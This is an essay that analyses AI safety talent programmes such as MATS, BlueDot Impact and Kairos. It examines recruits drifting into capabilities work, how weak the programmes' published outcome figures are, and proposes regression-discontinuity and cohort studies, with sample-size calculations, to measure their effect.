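Simple mathematics supports the commenter's suggestion about the existing balance. Suppose there are S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers, and only the ratio S/C matters. One more safety researcher raises the ratio by 1/C, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about S/C², which is S/C times as much. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, c is therefore 0.1. Even a programme that sent 500 people into each field would improve the balance, from 10 capabilities researchers per safety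 researcher to 7.

The sizes of the two fields matter as well as their ratio. If both doubled, the ratio would stay the same, but dangerous AI might arrive sooner and leave governments less time to prepare. The guesses are also about typical capabilities researchers, whom MATS gave little weight partly because most of them worked on things like image generation, which it considered irrelevant to the danger. A MATS alum on a pretraining team at a frontier lab is working on what MATS worries about, so c should be higher for that person.

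Only an unusual person would offset the work of twenty safety workers, but an average wouldn't show whether the group included one. Suppose four of the five capabilities workers each offset a tenth of a safety worker's work, but the fifth founds a new frontier lab and offsets the work of 200. The net result is 95 − 0.4 − 200, a loss of about 105 safety workers. Unusual people can also do a lot of good. An alum told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Whether recruitment has helped so far depends more on a few founders than on how many alumni became ordinary engineers.

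The calculation also assumes that none of the five would have worked on capabilities without the programme. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have gone into AI anyway, since the typical one was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If 15 of 100 such students would have joined capabilities teams without a fellowship and only five do so with one, the fellowship has kept ten people out of capabilities work. If only two would have joined without it, the fellowship has added three. The published counts are consistent with both possibilities, and distinguishing between them would require a comparison group.

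### Whether EA protects against drift

The case for recruiting through EA rests partly on the idea that people with a considered moral philosophy are harder to tempt away from safety work. Jeyapragasan admitted that strong ethical commitments might do more to change careers in the long run than alarm at what AI can do. People who joined mainly to protect themselves may realize how little one career improves their own chance of survival and leave for a better-paid job. An EA recruit who cares equally about strangers still has a reason to stay.

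EA reasoning can lead people into frontier labs. Someone who asks how to do the most good may conclude that a powerful company needs thoughtful staff, that a less careful person would otherwise take the job, or that the experience will be useful later. Around the start of 2024, a critic, Remmelt, complained that 80,000 Hours was advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, such as product management and technical support. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs Remmelt objected to because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting. It defended the rest, arguing that a non-safety job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

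That may be good advice for a few people, but it also means a committed effective altruist who followed EA's best-known careers adviser could end up doing capabilities work. Remmelt thought the endorsement itself did harm, because a community that sends people to the labs can't easily persuade the public that the labs are behaving recklessly.

The history of the labs doesn't suggest that EA gives much protection against drift either. Anthropic has links to EA, yet it builds some of the world's most capable models. Its defenders can reply that it employs many safety researchers and that safety work needs access to the best models. Kidd partly agrees, saying in the Cognitive Revolution interview that a company with competitive but safer models could show regulators what is possible, but also calling the race between the labs very reckless. People who disagree about Anthropic will therefore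 disagree about whether joining it counts as drift.

Mechanize is a clearer case. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded the company in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize set out to make the training environments and tests that AI developers would need to automate all work. Its founders said this automation could bring enormous abundance. Many people in AI safety felt betrayed because they had seen Epoch's research as a contribution to their cause.

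The founders of Mechanize hadn't run out of safety jobs, and they argued openly for what they were doing. EA doesn't rule out their conclusion, since someone who wants to do the most good has a reason to speed up AI if they think the danger is small and the benefits are huge. However, working for an organization with EA funding doesn't make someone an effective altruist, so this case is better evidence about EA's networks than about its philosophy.

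Famous cases can't show how often EA recruits leave safety work, because so many people in the field came through EA, whether they stayed or left. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often EA and non-EA recruits leave.

The MATS figures are weak evidence that non-EA recruits drift away from safety work more often. The 2024 survey covered people who joined by summer 2023, when MATS first advertised its programme to a broad audience. The newer career data show more capabilities work and probably include more people from outside the old networks. But the difference could also arise if frontier labs had hired more people, or if the 2024 survey had missed those who left.

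EA may also keep people in safety work through friendship more than philosophy. One alum told MATS that without a "competent and caring community" they probably wouldn't be as committed to an AI safety career. Another felt they had no place in the community and lost some of their interest. Neel Nanda, who had found AI safety through EA, nearly took a job at a trading firm. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he instead tried three internships, then found a fantastic mentor at Anthropic and research that suited him, after which he was very likely to stay in the field. A standalone AI safety group can offer friends and mentors without teaching moral philosophy.

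### Keeping people in the field

Funding safety jobs would help people who leave because they can't find one. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, worried about financial responsibility and a stable career before he received a personal grant. After that, in his words, "there was no excuse anymore". But a short grant may only postpone the problem. The alum who found short-term grants too stressful needed a salary for a year or two, and anyone with children or a visa that depends on having a job would need the same.

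A participant in an online discussion suggested that safety organizations hire far more people than they need, to keep them out of capabilities work. Someone replied that this would reward people for threatening to leave. The first person then proposed paying slightly less than a recruit could earn elsewhere. This would deter some people who only wanted the money, but also those who couldn't afford the difference. It also wouldn't supply the senior researchers needed to supervise all the new staff.

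The cost of keeping someone out of capabilities work depends heavily on who gets the posts. Suppose a funder gives 50 fellows without jobs a year's work at $120,000 each, or $6 million in total. If ten of them would otherwise have joined capabilities teams, the funder has paid $600,000 for each person it kept out that year. If only two would have, the cost is $3 million each. Since nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, the fellows' research needs to be useful as well.

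Helping recruits find jobs is a cheaper way to keep them in safety work. In the 2024 survey, 39% of alumni told MATS that job recommendations would be valuable and 46% wanted more connections to research collaborators, even though MATS had held a career fair at each of the last four programmes. A job search can last a year, so a programme could offer help beyond the afternoon of a fair. It could ask fellows about their plans a month before the end, introduce each of them to two or three employers, and call them after three months and after a year. It would also learn from these calls who had left the field and why. Recruits from outside EA probably need the introductions most, because they know fewer people in the field.

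Advisers should discuss jobs at frontier labs team by team. They can ask who will set the recruit's goals, what the team has released in the past year, and whether a manager can move people to other work. They should also ask whether the recruit needs to be at a lab. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that researchers outside the labs do excellent work on the inner workings of freely available models, though some other research benefits from the newest models. Remmelt asked 80,000 Hours to include in each lab job advertisement a link to its own advice on reducing the harm such jobs can do. That would take a few minutes per advertisement, and readers who go straight to the job board would see the advice before applying.

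Anyone who joins a lab can decide beforehand what would make them leave. "I'll leave if the work becomes harmful" is too vague, because the work changes gradually and each step looks reasonable. A more useful limit might be "I will ask to move if my manager judges me mainly on the model's performance for two reviews in a row, and I will resign if I can't move within three months." The recruit could give a copy of this limit to a friend outside the company who agrees to ask about it twice a year. They should also keep enough savings to live on for six months, so that they can afford to resign.

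There is no evidence yet on whether such promises work, and a person can always rewrite them. But anyone who does has to explain to the friend what has changed, whereas the researcher who agreed to help for six weeks never had to give such an explanation.

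## Measuring whether recruitment worked

Training programmes usually judge themselves by how many of their alumni work in AI safety, but that number includes people who would have entered the field anyway. Measuring how many people a programme added to the field requires comparing its alumni with similar people who didn't take part. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for published comparisons like this from 17 programmes and found none.

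### What placement counts leave out

Results from BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, show how much a measure of recruitment depends on who is counted. In 2022 it offered 342 people places on an AI alignment course, at a cost of roughly £440 each, or £150,000 in total. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of them were already working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were doing so more or less full time about two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot judged from their earlier plans and later survey answers that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

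| Whom to count as a success | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now working in AI safety | 123 | £1,200 |
| Everyone who entered the field after applying | 105 | £1,400 |
| People BlueDot thinks it brought in | 20 | £7,500 |

The bottom row leaves out any help the course gave the other 85, who told BlueDot that it got them into useful jobs sooner. But 20 may also be too many, because ChatGPT came out that November and some people with no plans to work on AI would have become interested in it anyway. BlueDot could have roughly estimated how many by looking up the careers of the 108 applicants it didn't offer places to.

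BlueDot Impact's current website is much less informative. The organization says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or saying how many graduates it checked. It also says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of those alumni would be more than 2,500 people, a large share of the field. So either the 25% applies to a smaller group of graduates or "impactful" includes many jobs outside AI safety.

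The number of successes a programme can honestly report may depend heavily on how it defines success. Of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension at MATS, about 22 were soon working full time on AI safety, but only two had jobs at technical safety organizations, and about six had not found employment.

Several organizations can also count the same recruit. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of the more than 200 fellows ERA has supported and includes 12 testimonials, but gives no placement rate. One of the 27 is Gabriel Mukobi, who came to AI through Stanford's EA group and founded the university's AI safety group. All three organizations could fairly call Mukobi a success, but adding up their totals would count one researcher three times.

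Even a recruit who would never have found the job alone may not add much to the field, because the employer might have hired someone equally good. Suppose a fellowship places 40 people in safety jobs, and 25 of them would have found such jobs without it. If employers would have filled ten of the other 15 jobs with someone equally good, the fellowship has added five people's work. The only organization Thomas-Walters found that came close to addressing this was 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 people it had headhunted for employers that weren't otherwise considering them. The problem matters most for junior researchers, who are plentiful and easier to replace than a head of operations.

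A programme that adds nobody to the field can still be useful, because employers learn something about an applicant from a place on a competitive fellowship, and this saves them time. When a reader pointed this out, Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person without it.

### What 17 programmes publish

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, used AI to search the programmes' public claims and then checked each figure against the original page.

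| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Some of the best-looking figures appear only in advertising. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, says in an appeal for donations that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) have succeeded. Neither has published an impact report. MATS publishes reports, with more caveats, but it too relies on asking alumni what difference it made. In its 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without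 MATS, a figure that combines two very different answers. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such people would probably have entered the field anyway, but someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor.

AI Safety Camp, the oldest of the 17, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. The assessors' estimates show how much a survey can overstate a program's effect if satisfied alumni are more likely to answer. Of 24 people who answered, four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If the camp had made no difference to anyone who didn't answer, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%. The assessors also looked into the careers of 101 participants and found eight who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. They thought this 8% was the most reasonable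 estimate.

The camp has never had a grant from a major funder, and Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded organizations tended to share the fewest details. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. That explanation is plausible, but it also means funders have been paying for programmes without insisting on public evidence.

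Kairos reported in 2026 that around 80 people had got full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. It had an AI agent look up past participants, then checked each match by hand and kept only people at organizations it considered committed to the mission. This avoids the bias that arises when only some people answer a survey. The definition is also stricter than most, so Kairos may well have missed some people. But it doesn't say how many participants it searched for, so readers can't work out what share of them got these jobs.

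Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large share of the 80. It reaches people early, many of them had not been through any other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after. This is decent evidence that no other programme was responsible, but weaker evidence that these people needed a programme at all, since a student keen enough to apply to SPAR might have kept looking until they found another opportunity.

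Thomas-Walters complains that Kairos raised $50 million based on this "shallow retrospective". Coefficient Giving may have had other evidence. Kidd says it has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and he expects that it did the same for other large grantees. Another reader wished it would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million. Until it does, nobody else can check them and other programmes can't learn from them.

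The review did prompt one programme to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The programme, ML4Good, runs short training camps. It says the assessment gives the response rate of its alumni survey, estimates results for those who didn't answer, and includes the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good chose its measures after teaching the alumni but before surveying them. It has no comparison group yet but aims to follow applicants rejected from its next cohort.

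### Comparing applicants near the admission line

Oversubscribed programmes already have a comparison group, because they have scores and contact details for the people they turned away. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Economists have used this method to study start-up accelerators, which also admit small groups by score. The method depends on applicants near the cut-off being similar, and there is some evidence that they are. A senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers and found that the two who had done best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

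1. The programme chooses an outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Researchers find out what applicants on both sides of the line are doing, mostly from public profiles and conference papers.
3. They estimate how the outcome rises with the score on each side, and measure any sudden jump at the line. The jump is the estimated effect of getting in.

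Suppose the cutoff score is 7.0, and 60% of people who scored between 7.0 and 7.5 are in safety work, compared with 45% of those who scored between 6.5 and 7.0. On both sides of the cutoff, the share in safety work rises by ten percentage points for each extra point of score. The two groups' average scores differ by about half a point, which accounts for five of the 15 percentage points between them and leaves ten as the programme's estimated effect.

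Programmes collected the scores for a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says they would therefore need applicants' consent or a documented legal justification to analyse them, and should remove names first.

The design measures what a programme does for the applicants it only just admits, who may not be the ones who matter most. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that its camps are run mainly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. That is often true, but if a programme saves an exceptional researcher a year, that year could be worth more than someone else's whole career. The result would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

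People who narrowly miss one fellowship tend to apply for others. If half of those rejected by MATS join a similar programme, MATS could look useless even though fellowships in general help a great deal. Researchers would need to record which programmes each applicant joined later.

### Kidd's objections

Kidd said MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters thought this focus on speed made the study easier, because researchers can observe how long people take to find their first safety job. If fellows took eight months on average and near-miss applicants took 14, MATS could claim to have saved fellows about six months.

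Kidd also objected to a stronger test, in which MATS would pick some fellows by lottery. A commenter with a background in global health had suggested trying this for one round, and another thought it would be fair among applicants whom nobody could confidently rank. Kidd replied that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so MATS can't make them accept lottery winners. He also expects AGI within a few years. He said a slightly worse cohort could waste the best mentors' time, and that the most important results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

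These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, looking them up doesn't require mentors to take anyone they didn't choose, and it doesn't make any cohort worse. It also doesn't require waiting for results, because applicants whom MATS rejected in 2024 have already had two years to find work.

Mentors' choices complicate the comparison, because MATS has no single admission line. In summer 2026, MATS used a central skill score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, but most of those applicants still got no offer. The closest equivalent to a near miss is an applicant whom a mentor ranked but MATS didn't admit. Researchers could compare the 63 such applicants from that summer with the lowest-ranked fellows in the same streams.

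*Impact Analyst* (2026), a MATS job advertisement, says MATS's understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will build a system for tracking fellows' careers and research, and estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor instead of counting outcomes. The advertisement doesn't mention tracking rejected applicants.

### A study of who stays in safety work

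The admission-line design would show whether programmes help, but not whether non-EA recruits do as well as EA recruits. To compare the two groups, researchers would need to record how people entered and what they believed when they entered, because later success or disappointment could change how they describe both.

| When | What to record | How |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Route into the field, involvement in EA, reasons for applying, ranking of AI risks, technical background | Questions that selectors can't see |
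| Decision | Score, offer, and whether the applicant accepted | Programme's own records |
| After 6, 18 and 36 months | Employer, role, research topic, other programmes joined, any move to capabilities work | Public profiles and a short paid survey |

Applicants will give more honest answers about EA and extinction if they know selectors won't read them. The follow-ups should include rejected applicants, who would have little reason to reply without payment. One reader of the review suggested $50 each. Three payments of $50 to 2,000 people would cost $300,000, or 0.6% of Kairos's grant, though staff would cost more.

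The researchers should publish their definitions of job categories before they see any results. The categories could be safety work, capabilities work, a mixture of the two, and everything else, with examples of hard cases, such as an alignment team that mostly improves a chatbot. Two people should classify each job separately, without knowing which route the applicant came through or whether they got in. Publishing the plan first would also stop a programme from running the analysis privately and releasing it only if the results were favourable.

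To study prioritization, the researchers could give experts a one-paragraph description of each person's current project and ask how much the project would reduce risk if it succeeded. Experts will disagree, so each description should go to several with different views. Comparing these projects with the first survey would show whether people who arrived worried about bias were still working on it three years later, and whether EA recruits had been more willing to change topics.

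A difference between the two routes might still have another cause. If EA recruits were older and had fewer offers from frontier labs, they might stay in safety work for those reasons. The researchers could compare people of similar age, training and experience, but they can't assign anyone to discover AI safety through EA.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 5% of recruits from one route move to capabilities work within three years, and 10% from the other. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist (5% significance). With rates p₁ and p₂ and equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

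n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Detecting a larger difference requires fewer people.

| Comparison | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% against 10% move to capabilities work | 430 |
| 5% against 15% | 140 |
| 5% against 20% | 70 |
| 60% against 70% are in safety work | 350 |

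A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, so it would take more than seven cohorts to reach 860 people, even if exactly half had come through EA. With 60 fellows in each group, a single cohort would be enough to reliably distinguish a 5% rate only from a rate of about 22% or more. A programme that compared its own EA and non-EA alumni would therefore probably find no clear difference, and might wrongly conclude that there wasn't one. If researchers lost track of a fifth of the participants, they would need to start with about 540 in each group.

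Smaller programmes cannot enrol enough people on their own, since ARENA takes about 30 at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16. But research fellowships together expected to train at least 2,000 people in 2026, so one year's intake would be enough if a little under half of them took part and the two routes were equally common. The admission-line study needs a similar number of people near the line. Testing whether admission helps non-EA recruits ten percentage points more than EA recruits would take about four times as many people as detecting a ten-point benefit overall.

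### A shared database

Kairos is building a database, the Talent Commons, that could make this practical. Programmes use it to share information about participants and job applicants who consent, and Kairos is testing it with several organizations in the United States. Candidates will be able to see their profiles, add to them or opt out. Kairos mainly wants employers to use the database to find staff, but says it could also be used for joint applications to research programmes and to track the effects of recruitment.

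If each person had one record, Mukobi would count once across three programmes instead of three times. Researchers could see when someone MATS rejected went to ARENA, and could combine small cohorts without asking each programme for a separate file. They could also find out how many people apply to every programme, are rejected by all of them and leave the field, which alumni surveys can't show.

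A hiring database has drawbacks as a research tool, though. People looking for work will present themselves as employers want to see them, and someone who has joined a capabilities team has good reason to opt out. The database would have to store answers about EA and extinction separately, where no employer or selector could read them. Kairos also runs some of the programmes the study would judge, so an outside researcher should do the analysis. Kidd would like an independent evaluator for AI safety, similar to GiveWell, and says he would fund one if MATS didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

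Coefficient Giving is better placed to get programmes to cooperate, because it funds so many of them. It has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees monitor their outcomes. Thomas-Walters recommends adding a box to application forms that asks whether researchers may use the applicant's data, and Coefficient Giving could start by requiring this of every programme it funds. Programmes that add the box now could start tracking their next round of applicants, including those they reject.
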